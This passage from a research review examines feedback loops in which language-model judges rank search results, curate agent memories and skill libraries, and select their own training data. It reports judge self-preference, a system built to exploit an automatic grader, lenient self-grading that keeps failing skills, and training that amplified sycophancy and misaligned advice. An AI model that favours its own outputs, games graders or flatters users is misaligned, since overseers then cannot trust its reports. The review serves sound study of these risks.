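### Whether the bias can be reduced

If a retriever learns its source bias, a company can change that bias without changing the model that writes the text. Huang and colleagues tried two methods, one of which was to use as negatives only passages that people had marked relevant to other questions, so that positives and negatives had a similar style. They measured bias on a scale from −1, where machine text takes all of the top five places, to +1, where human text does. The average moved from −0.097 with standard training to −0.023. But the retriever also became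 less accurate, because it no longer trained on the difficult negatives that help it tell similar passages apart.

The other method needs no retraining. When a language model rewrites a passage, the passage's embedding tends to move in much the same direction whatever the subject. That direction overlaps with the one that leads from negatives to positives in MS MARCO. The team averaged these movements to get a direction n of length one, then removed each passage's component along it:

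corrected embedding = v − (v · n) n

Two passages that differ only along n then get the same embedding. This left 10% to 67% of the original bias on five datasets, depending on the retriever. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests on passages by Qwen3 32B, although the team had calculated n from passages by Llama 2.

Source bias therefore looks reducible, but neither method removes it reliably. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor but not the only cause, since changing the negative examples also changes the difficulty of training. Even an unbiased retriever would not restore the balance between human and machine text if machine text kept arriving faster.

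### When the grader shares the ranker's mistakes

The company could look for these problems by grading its search results, but a language model used as the grader may miss them. Circularity means using the same or a closely related model both to produce a ranking and to grade it. The grades are then not an independent check in the sense of Premise 4.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with data from TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. The organisers of a 2024 competition had graded the entries with both human assessors and Umbrela, a language-model judge. Among the top 60 entries, the human assessors and Umbrela disagreed about which system was better in only 8% of pairs. Dietz and colleagues then reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades and compared the systems again.

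The reordering improved the results by human standards, so a good judge can make a good ranker. But Umbrela greatly overstated their quality. It gave twelve systems more than 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while human grades put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human graders now disagreed on 18% of pairs, and the published correlation for the top 20 systems implies 28% among those. This is an extreme case, because the team used the same grades for ranking and evaluation. It still shows that a judge that agrees with people on systems built without it may not agree with them on systems built with it.

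Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, examined how far self-preference extends to related models. They turned eight rerankers (models that reorder the first results of a search) from three families into judges. Each judge graded plain BM25 results and the results of all eight rerankers, and tended to rate its own reranker highest and others from the same family next. For example, the judge built from the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA put that model first and the 13-billion version second, while the judge built from the larger model reversed the order.

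The first of these results is largely arithmetic. A reranker sorts passages by score, and a judge built from it counts a passage as relevant if its score passes a cut-off. Every passage the judge accepts therefore ranks above every passage it rejects, so no other ordering of the same candidates can do better by the judge's own grades. This arithmetic does not explain the preference for the same family. It also does not explain why judges from the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families rated each other's rerankers well but rated those of the third family, Rank1, much lower, sometimes close to plain BM25. Human grades placed Rank1 clearly above BM25. Related models, and sometimes unrelated ones, seem to make similar mistakes about relevance.

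The rerankers did not write the passages, so none of this is self-preference. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested preferences for rankings and for writing separately, and got different results. To test preferences for rankings, they compared language-model rankers with an ideal ranking of 100 retrieved passages, ordered by human relevance grade. The table shows ranking scores on 43 TREC queries from 2019, based on human grades and on Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades.

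| Method for ordering the passages | Score from human grades | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Order of the human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Gemini placed every language-model ranker in the study above the ideal ranking. One of them, RankT5, uses a different model, so the result does not depend on the judge and ranker both being versions of Gemini. The comparison assumes that the human grades are right, and Gemini may have been correct to mark the ideal ranking down where an assessor made a mistake. But such mistakes would have to be very common to explain why Gemini reversed the order for every language-model ranker.

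For the second test, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages did not get higher grades, and got slightly more low ones. Replacing the passages in the ideal ranking with their rewritten versions did not significantly change the ranking's score. RankT5 scored the original and rewritten passages nearly the same. Balog and colleagues found a strong bias towards language-model rankings but no sign of bias towards language-model writing. They tested only one combination of writer and judge, and the judge used a four-point scale, which could hide a preference too small to change a passage's grade.

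### A higher score for the same service

Suppose the hosting company tests its search on 100 support questions, showing the agent one note for each, and 70 of the notes solve the customer's problem. The judge approves 60 of those 70 and 10 of the 30 that fail, so the search also gets a score of 70. An engineer then tunes the search to raise this score, and the new version replaces each of the 30 rejected notes with one the judge approves.

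The score rises to 100. But 10 of the rejected notes had worked, and if only 10 of the 30 replacements work, the search still solves 70 problems. If 20 of them work, it solves 80, a real improvement but only a third as large as the rise in the score. Either way, the company can no longer use the judge to find where its search fails, because the judge approves every note the search now shows.

Balog and colleagues cite a competition in which a system built to exploit Umbrela came fifth by automatic grading and 28th by human grading. They also report that Microsoft retrains parts of its Bing search engine on labels from language models, though it regularly compares those labels with the judgments of trained people. Such comparisons work only if the people judge before they see the model's labels. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer before giving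 their own were more likely to agree with it, even when it was plainly wrong.

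## Agent memories and skill libraries that grade themselves

An agent can use one model to write, retrieve, grade and delete the notes in its memory. Because the model's weights stay fixed and the notes are readable text, researchers can insert an error into the memory, track how it spreads and remove it.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one classified network traffic by type of attack. Each started with 100 to 180 example records. For each new task, it retrieved one to four similar records and could then store its own result as a new record.

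The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the team calls experience-following. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent copies the error and can store the copy in memory too. To confirm that errors in memory hurt performance, the team compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same records but saw the correct path in each. The corrected version did better from the start. Its lead grew when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model to choose what to store, and shrank when the agent stored only results that matched the known answer.

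The table shows each agent's success rate under four rules for storing new records.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital agent did much better with a fallible judge than with none, but the driving agent did worse with one than if it had stored nothing. The number of records does not explain the driving agent's result. It ended with 1,161 records when the language model chose what to keep and 1,178 when the answer key was used, but its success rates differed by 14 points.

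The published totals also show that the judges were lenient. When a language model chose what to store, the hospital agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly but stored 1,781 new records. It must therefore have stored at least 1,031 of its roughly 1,640 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of at least 63%. This judge was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The network agent had a separate grading prompt, and the same calculation gives a false-pass rate of at least 54%.

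In principle, later results could be used to remove these errors. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it several times with poor average results. When the results came from the answer key, success rose for all three agents, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When they came from the same language model that had let the errors in, success rose by 0.7 points for the hospital agent but fell by 3.0 for the driving agent and 7.6 for the network agent.

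Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved needs no judge. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and lowered average scores by at most 1.5 points. The average could still hide the loss of rarely needed notes, such as the engineer's on the old storage controller. Nous Research's Hermes agent also archives unused skills. By default, it archives only those it created and keeps the ones that shipped with the software, so the clean-up tends to lower the own share.

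### Correcting the memory and correcting the conversation

Deleting a bad record may come too late if the error has already influenced what people say to the agent. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced single errors through 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns each. At turn 3 they replaced a correct reply with one that contained a false statement, such as one about the user's plans or preferences. The agent could then save the error to memory, or the user could accept it and base the next question on it. The team ran each conversation in four versions, with the error in the memory, in the dialogue, in both or in neither.

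Having the error in both places raised the share of replies that repeated it one turn later by 58 percentage points for a small Qwen model and 64 for a small OLMo model. After 12 turns, the increases had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory than in ordinary replies, and a direct question could bring it back after the agent had stopped mentioning it.

For the Qwen model, the team also tried repairs shortly after the error. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. A company that finds a false note should therefore delete it and check the open tickets in which the agent has repeated it.

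How long the error lasted depended on the design of the memory. In these runs the agent rewrote its memory after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared. When the team stored each exchange as a separate entry, as the support agent does with its notes, the false entry remained in memory for the rest of the conversation.

The analysis kept only conversations where the false statement had reached the memory, so it does not measure how often agents save errors. No judge approved any of the entries, so the errors were retained because of automatic saving.

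### Retiring skills by their results

The stakes are higher with a skill library because one skill can affect every task of its kind. On SkillsBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, skills written by human experts raised success rates by 16.2 points. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, that skills written by the models themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, report no change from model-written skills and blame poor upkeep more than poor writing. They define library drift as the point at which an agent does worse with its library than without it. In their account, untested skills pile up, near-duplicates crowd useful skills out of the search results, and stale advice then causes failures that look as if the tasks were simply hard.

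Their remedy is a system that Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe in *Ratchet* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 fills all the language-model roles. For each programming task it picks one skill or none and writes a solution, which unit tests then mark as right or wrong. After a failure, the model labels what went wrong. Three failures of the same kind prompt it to write a new skill, following a fixed style guide. The software keeps a score for every skill:

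contribution = (successes − failures) / uses

It retires a skill that has at least 100 uses and a contribution of −0.10 or less, which means a success rate of 45% or less. The library holds at most 50 active skills. When it is full, a new skill replaces the one with the lowest contribution.

On 40 held-out tasks from a set that was hard for Opus 4.7, the success rate rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds. In a shorter test on repairing real software, the success rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87%. The table shows the results on the programming tasks when the team changed one setting at a time. The change in success compares the last ten rounds with the first ten.

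| Version | Change in success | Active skills at end | Retired skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +32.8 points | 50 | 89 |
| Model never sees the skills | +0.2 | 42 | 15 |
| No style guide | +18.7 | 50 | 84 |
| Room for 100 active skills | +31.7 | 100 | 55 |
| Retirement after 20 uses, at 50% success or less | −1.9 | 2 | 51 |

The skills clearly helped, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from retirement, because the team never ran the system with retirement switched off. The last row shows that retiring skills too quickly can empty a library and wipe out its benefit. The papers call this result active harm, but with so few tasks, sampling noise alone could produce a drop of about 1.9 points. No run let the library grow without limit, so these experiments don't test the crowding that is central to the idea of library drift.

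The contribution score has its own weakness because it measures how often tasks succeed, not how much the skill improves them. Suppose a skill raises the success rate on very hard tasks from 26% to 40%. Its contribution is −0.20, so the software retires it. The software would keep a skill that lowers the success rate on easy tasks from 90% to 60%, because its contribution is +0.20. This may partly explain why the stricter rule left only two skills. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes alternatives that compare results with and without a skill. One labels a skill as nearly learned if tasks succeed at least 60% of the time with it and the agent keeps at least 85% of that success without it.

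Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on performance, assuming the score is unbiased. The expected success rate can fall at most 0.35 below the no-skill rate. That total combines the retirement margin (0.10) with allowances for sampling error (0.20) and for unlucky records across all 50 skills (0.05). Since the agent solved 25.8% of the tasks without skills, the limit is below zero and guarantees nothing in this experiment.

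### Why more evidence does not expose a lenient judge

Unit tests rarely pass faulty code, but a report or a reply to a customer has no unit tests. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every self-improving loop of this kind assumes a reliable measure of success, which many real applications lack. The usual substitute is a language-model judge.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Curator*, tested how such a judge's mistakes affect retirement. They deliberately corrupted the verdicts of a grader whose original verdicts were known and repeatable, so they could attribute any change to the corruption. The main test was report writing, with code generation as a cross-check. Retirement kept working when they flipped failures to passes and passes to failures at equal rates. But when they flipped only failures to passes, retirement stopped beyond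 a sharp threshold, and no amount of further data could restart it.

A short calculation with a rule like Ratchet's shows where such a threshold comes from. Let p be a skill's true success rate and f the share of failures that the judge passes. Then:

observed success rate = p + (1 − p) · f

Suppose the support agent has a skill for restarting servers that works 20% of the time, and the company retires any skill whose observed success rate is below 50%. In 100 uses, the skill succeeds 20 times and fails 80 times. If the judge passes 37.5% of the failures, it adds 30 false passes to the 20 real successes, and the record shows 50%. The general threshold for a retirement line T is:

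f = (T − p) / (1 − p)

If the judge passes exactly 37.5% of failures, the skill's recorded success rate sits at the cutoff, and chance decides whether a review catches it. Above that rate, more data makes the skill less likely to be caught. If the judge passes half of the failures, a true success rate of 20% is recorded as about 60%. A review after 100 uses would still catch the skill about 2% of the time, through a run of bad luck, but a review after 1,000 uses would almost never catch it. Extra uses, like EARM's repeated scores, reduce the noise but not the bias.

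If a skill needs a 50% success rate to be kept, a judge that passes more than half of all failures protects even a skill that never works. This much leniency is realistic. The figures for the hospital and network agents imply false-pass rates of at least 63% and 54%, and the database agent that Asadolahi and colleagues studied accepted 76% of its own wrong answers. *SkillMentor* (2026) removes a skill when its success rate drops below 5%, so even a judge with a false-pass rate just over 5% could keep a useless skill there indefinitely. The system in *You Live More Than Once* (2026) disables a skill only if there is evidence of harm and too little evidence of benefit, and false passes could count as evidence of benefit.

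False failures work differently, as the table shows for the skills that work 20% and 60% of the time.

| Judge's errors | Record of the 20% skill | Record of the 60% skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| Passes 37.5% of failures | 50% | 75% |
| Fails 37.5% of successes | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 52.5% |

If the only errors are false failures, the company loses its good skill, but the agent can write a replacement, and Ratchet keeps retired skills on file so someone can restore them. If the only errors are false passes, the bad skill stays in use with a respectable record. If both errors occur at the same rate, the two skills' records move towards 50% without crossing it, so the company still retires the bad skill but needs more uses to be sure.

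In the experiments, false passes disabled retirement in both report writing and code generation, at every failure rate tested. Retirement kept working only with graders that gave almost no false passes, such as automatic tests. The quality of the agent's work fell only where false passes also stopped the agent from writing new skills. Elsewhere quality held steady, so a company that watched only overall quality would have missed the problem.

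Ratchet's design suggests why. If the judge is equally lenient towards every skill, false passes raise all the records but keep them in the same order, as in the second row of the table. A full library can then still displace its worst skill whenever a new one arrives, even though the retirement rule no longer removes any. The team therefore counted displacements and retirements separately. However, the agent writes new skills from recorded failures. When the judge hides too many failures, the agent stops writing new skills, and nothing displaces the bad ones.

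Zhang and colleagues propose a simple test for companies to run before relying on a judge. The company plants known defects in some outputs and counts how many the judge passes. It can then use the count to determine which side of the threshold its judge is on.

### Judges that cannot solve the task

Where false passes come from is the subject of Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They model a judge that has no answer key and therefore works out its own answer, then approves any answer that matches. Suppose each question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and its mistakes fall evenly on the others. Then:

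chance of approving a right answer = c

chance of approving a wrong answer = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options, a judge that solves 60% of the questions approves 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones. A judge that solves only 25% approves 25% of each, so its verdicts don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of questions the judge solves, c, has to be above 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess among k options, for the judge to approve right answers more often than wrong ones.

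The team tested this with Claude Sonnet judging answers by the smaller Claude Haiku. They measured judging accuracy as how often Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Sonnet could solve only 27% of the five-option research mathematics questions, and its judging accuracy on them was 49%. It could solve 57% of the factual questions, and its judging accuracy on those was 74%. In one case, Haiku reached 79% when judging graduate-level science, above the predicted maximum of 69%. That test compared answers to different questions, so a judge could score well by spotting which questions were easy.

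Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which revisions of a skill to keep, in two or three runs per setting. On mathematics, the agent scored 24% when the judge could not tell right from wrong, 35% when the choice was random, and 36% when the answer key decided. On factual questions, a judge that had passed the screening test accepted no harmful revisions, but it rejected so many good ones that the agent scored 83%, compared with 88% under random choice. With so few runs, the difference in the kinds of error the judges made is more informative than the final scores.

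The model applies to questions with one right answer and no outside evidence. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The support agent, for example, can see whether a server starts after a restart even if it doesn't know why the server failed to start.

The formula for wrong answers assumes that the judge and the writer make unrelated mistakes, and this assumption matters more for a self-grading agent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the judge approves more wrong answers than the formula predicts. A judge that can solve 60% of the questions is useless if it also approves 60% of the wrong answers. A model that grades its own notes may well have this problem, since whatever misled it when it wrote a note may mislead it again when it checks the result.

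A judge can also favour its own entries because it shares their mistakes, even if it doesn't prefer its own style. For example, an agent may approve its own wrong note because it still holds the same misconception, yet catch a different mistake in an engineer's note. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also tried substitutes with the same wrong answer.

### Thirty rounds of rewriting

Agents also edit the skills they store, and an edit can remove knowledge without deleting an entry. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to find problems in and improve skills written by human experts. Each model rewrote each skill thirty times in a row, with no task to test it on, no results to look at and no judge. The same model then used the rewritten skill.

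| Benchmark | Expert's skill | After 30 rewrites | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | not tested |
| Logical reasoning | 86.2% | 71.4% | about 71% |
| Medical calculations | 89.7% | 78.7% | 81.1% |

Every model did worse with its rewritten skills on every benchmark. On SkillsBench, a single rewrite lowered the score by 7.1 points, almost half of the final loss.

To see what the rewriting removed, the team asked each model to write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then divided the expert's skill into items, such as a paragraph, a command or a list entry, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten remained, compared with only 23.1% of those found in none. A language model judged which items remained, but a second model found a similar gap on a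 sample. The rewritten skills had moved towards what the model would have written unaided, and most of what disappeared was knowledge that only the expert had supplied.

The loss of this knowledge caused much of the decline. When the team put back only the items that the model never wrote by itself, the success rate on SkillsBench rose from 25.7% to 34.5%. Putting back only the other lost items raised it to 30.1%. The team also tagged the expert-only items in the original skills with an instruction to follow them closely. This raised success by 4.8 points on average without changing the expert's text.

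This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing growth in a model's own content, and it involved no judge. In the support store, the engineer's note on the storage controller might still carry the engineer's name after thirty rounds of polishing, even though most of its content was what the agent would have written anyway. The own share would not reflect this change. A researcher testing for favouritism in scoring would have to stop the agent from rewriting notes, because the two effects would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

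### Whose errors stay

These studies directly show that agents copy wrong records, that wrong records last longer in memory than in conversation, and that a lenient judge can keep a failing skill in use no matter how long its track record gets. None of them isolates growth in the model's own share of stored entries caused by excess self-preference.

Ratchet's library and the database agent's memory each have only one author, so that author's share of the entries cannot grow. The driving agent's memory started with records from another source, and the agent's own share rose from zero to about 85%. That share reached the same level whether a language model or the answer key chose the new records, because all of them came from the agent. *The Blind Curator* deliberately added false passes, which was the right way to isolate their effect, but it does not show how often a judge would wrongly pass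 its own skills compared with someone else's.

Retirement rules would be a good place to look for entrenchment, because they can turn a small bias in the judge into a large difference in which skills survive. Suppose the agent and an engineer have each written a skill that works 20% of the time. The judge passes every success, but it also passes 40% of the failures of the agent's skill and 35% of the failures of the engineer's. The expected pass rates are therefore 52% and 48%. If the company reviews each skill once, after 100 uses, and retires those with a pass rate below 50%, it retires the agent's skill 31% of the time and the engineer's 62% of the time. If it waits for 1,000 uses, it retires them 10% and 89% of the time. Both skills should be retired, but collecting more of the judge's ratings makes the company more likely to retire only the engineer's.

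This is a calculation, which researchers could test by matching the two authors' skills by their success rates on automatic tests and running two copies of the library. The agent would judge one copy, and the other would use a judge that passes just as many failures overall but at the same rate for both authors. Both copies would have rewriting switched off and receive equal numbers of new skills from each author. If the agent's share still grew faster in the first copy, general leniency could not explain the difference.

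## Training on examples the model chose itself

A feedback loop can run through a model's weights instead of its stored notes. Suppose the hosting company has its agent pick the best of its own replies each month and then trains the agent on them. After a few months, the agent may give the same advice in the same style without retrieving anything. If the same model also judges the replies, the training changes the judge too.

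The agent wrote every reply in this training set, so its share starts at 100% and cannot grow. The traits that distinguish the replies it picks from those it rejects, such as a reassuring tone or a habit of blaming the customer's firewall, can still become more common.

### How a ranking changes the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model a question with an answer and adjusts the weights so that the answer becomes more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. A judge marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and training reduces this loss:

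loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually the same model before this round of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected answer, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, so the choice of reference matters a lot when a company repeats the process.

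In self-rewarding training, the same model writes several answers to each question, scores them, and trains on pairs of answers ranked by those scores. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, trace the method to a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues. Premise 2 holds because the model's scores shape its weights, and there is no independent check unless the developer adds one.

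Because the judge's own model wrote all the candidates, the judge can favour its more familiar answers but cannot favour itself over another author. If the company added engineers' replies to the candidates, the judge could also favour its own writing over theirs, which would complete the self-preference loop. None of the training experiments below has a judge choose between its own writing and someone else's.

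### Losing variety without a judge

Repeated training can narrow a model's output even without ranking. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's replies concerns the old storage controller, and the company trains each new model on 1,000 replies drawn at random from the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no reply about the controller, and a model that imitates such a sample exactly will never mention it. After ten rounds, the chance that the topic has disappeared is 84%. Rare material can be lost by chance in this way whether an engineer or a model first wrote it. This is a simple form of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output.

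*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023), an early study of language models, used logical expressions because a program could check whether they were correct. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the loss of variety without stopping it. In the best-known demonstration, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that indiscriminate training on model output can cause irreversible defects and make rare cases disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) responded that developers can avoid collapse if they keep the original data and add the synthetic data to it. The reply about the controller then remains in every training set, but its weight shrinks. If each round adds a batch as large as the original, the original makes up only 10% of the data after nine rounds.

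By 2026, the question had become which mixtures of synthetic and outside data are stable. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, review results on both sides and conclude that collapse is not universal. Wei and colleagues prove that when users' tastes drift, there is a single stable outcome if there is enough outside data, but their worst-case bound requires a lot of it. One round of selection can magnify the difference between two models by a factor of up to 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), where τ measures how sharply users choose. At τ = 1, when users prefer the best item to the worst by at most 7.4 to 1, the factor is 139. At that level, the bound alone guarantees stability only if synthetic data makes up less than 1% of the mix, though real systems may well tolerate far more.

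Keeping old data in the training set counters a loss of variety better than it counters a steady shift in one direction. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, found that accumulating data slowed the growth of a political lean in news text but did not stop it. A judge with fixed preferences could cause such a shift because it moves every run in the same direction, whereas the variety lost by chance differs between runs. To separate the judge's effect from chance, researchers need a control model that trains on its own output without selection.

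### What selection adds

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) included such a control. They fine-tuned open models to have particular faults and then trained each model once more on its own answers. One fault was sycophancy, which they measured by how often a model confirmed a user's wrong arithmetic. After training on plain answers with no selection, sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points when the model wrote three answers and trained on the one it gave the highest average log-probability per token, and by 7.8 points when the model revised each draft and trained on the revision.

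The answer with the highest average log-probability also has the lowest perplexity, so the three-answer method works like a judge that scores answers only on familiarity. The result suggests that such a judge can move a model in a direction that plain self-training does not. But the study reports a significant difference from the control for only one method, which kept answers that agreed across several formats. Sycophancy also increased when a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, made the selection, so self-judging was not essential. The increase was concentrated in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or please users. It averaged 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and was close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions.

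Africa and Mani attribute most of the overall change in faults to a shift in the kind of text the models trained on. High-scoring answers were rarely much more faulty than low-scoring ones, so selection alone could have little effect on the faults. The study covers only one round of training, and in its "self-rewarding" method the model scored a single answer instead of ranking several.

An earlier study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), examined self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without any change to its weights. The study tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on translation, mathematics and writing under constraints. Self-refinement made the answers more fluent but increased the models' bias in favour of their own output. The bias was smaller in larger models, and accurate outside feedback reduced it.

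This can happen even if the model's preferences haven't changed. When a model keeps revising an answer in response to its own criticism, the score it gives the answer can rise faster than the answer's quality. The same thing happened when Dietz and colleagues reordered search results by a judge's grades and then had the same judge grade them again.

Training can also weaken a judge's self-preference. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama models compared summaries of 100 news articles before and after fine-tuning. The smaller model's self-preference score started at 0.258 and the medium-sized model's at 0.238. Both fell after fine-tuning, and they fell most when the training data came from people. A judge trained on examples it chose itself may therefore become more or less biased, depending on the text it learns from.

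### Seven traits over repeated rounds

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether repeated training strengthens a tendency. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misaligned advice such as reckless investment tips, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

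In each cycle, the latest model wrote new text and the team trained the next model on it. GPT-4o-mini then scored how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the score of the model with the newly planted trait.

| Training text | Each cycle starts from | Result |
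|---|---|---|
| Answers to personal questions | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded; amplification was rare |
| Free-form documents, three traits | Initial model | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Free-form documents, one small model | Latest model | No clear amplification |
| DPO pairs, four traits | Latest model | Strong for "lucky" and "bliss", moderate for misanthropy, barely any for misalignment |
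| DPO pairs | Initial model | Almost none |

In the first two settings, amplification depended on small details. The "lucky" trait grew in two of the runs when planted with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle when planted with 26. In document training, the clearest amplification occurred with only 30 new documents per cycle and disappeared with 50. When the team repeated successful question-and-answer runs with new random choices, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also planted the trait afresh, it grew in only one of 170. With larger batches of 250 or 1,000 answers, "bliss" stayed roughly steady.

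Models that did amplify a trait often became useless. One "lucky" model produced little except emojis, and some "hopeless" ones repeated the same apology. A company would notice these failures quickly, but sycophancy was harder to spot because some models stayed fluent while praising plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

DPO was the exception to the general pattern. For each question, the team used an answer by the latest model as the chosen one and an answer by the initial model as the rejected one. When each cycle continued from the latest model, "lucky" and "bliss" grew across many settings. Coherence scores often stayed high, though sentences became much shorter. Taking the rejected answers from a more recent model gave similar results. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, growth appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large batch,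 and it stopped after the second cycle.

### How close this comes to a self-preferring judge

The 12 cases in 270 estimate how often repeated imitation strengthens a trait. Nobody selected the documents, so the figure does not measure what would happen if a judge picked the ones it preferred.

The DPO experiment selects answers by a fixed rule that always prefers the newer model's answer. The rule stands in for an extreme self-preferring judge, which would choose its own answer however bad it was. The support judge's preference of 55 to 50 is much weaker. If it compared equally good answers in 100 pairs, it would choose its own in about 52 and the other in 48. Most of these choices would cancel out, so the push towards its own answers at the start of each cycle would be about a twentieth as strong as in the DPO experiment. The push could also go the other way, since Yang and colleagues found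 nine models that disfavoured their own answers.

The formula for DPO helps explain why restarting works. Suppose a judge has a fixed preference for a certain phrase, and one ideal round of DPO multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the gains compound as they do in the fixed-size store, and the odds grow by a factor of 10.8 after 25 rounds. If each round starts from the initial model and uses it as the reference, the odds after any round are 1.1 times their initial value.

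Restarting does not protect ordinary fine-tuning in this way once a judge selects the examples. The replies the judge selects contain the phrase more often, so a restarted model that imitates them well will also use it more often, and the next selection adds to that increase. Roe and colleagues saw little growth in their restarted fine-tuning runs, but those runs had no judge.

Restarting from the initial model might work less well against self-preference than against planted traits. It removes a planted superstition because the initial model does not have one, but a judge usually prefers its own prose from the start, so a restart would leave that preference in place. The DPO runs also used a single model with four billion parameters, so they do not show how well either result carries over to larger models.

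The 15-point threshold keeps random variation in the scores from counting as growth, but it could miss a slow build-up. In the fixed-size store, the judge's bias raises the own share by only 14 points in six rounds, though own items eventually take over. Own share and trait scores measure different things, but a run whose trait score grew as slowly would not count as amplification if it stopped after six rounds. A trait that started above 85 could not count either, because its score could not rise by 15 points.

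### A guarantee of confidence

Fu and colleagues offer a more optimistic account of self-rewarding training. They prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start, using a judge that scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

score of an answer = log π(answer)

This judge scores an answer only by how familiar it is, measured as the total log-probability of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the total, so short answers tend to score higher. With a perplexity of 2, an answer of 100 tokens scores −69 and one of 200 tokens scores −139.

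The theorem limits how often the final model is still unsure of its own top answer, meaning the answer it considers most probable. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which it gives that answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most:

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Training runs for T rounds with n examples each. The starting model's uncertainty is κ₀, the average of one divided by the probability of its top answer. The second term in the bracket shrinks with every round, so a model that starts with high uncertainty eventually does about as well as one that starts with low uncertainty. The proof assumes that the top answer's probability is always at least some positive number c, and that its log-probability is always at least γ above the runner-up's. It also assumes that the kind of model used can represent the ideal result of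 an update.

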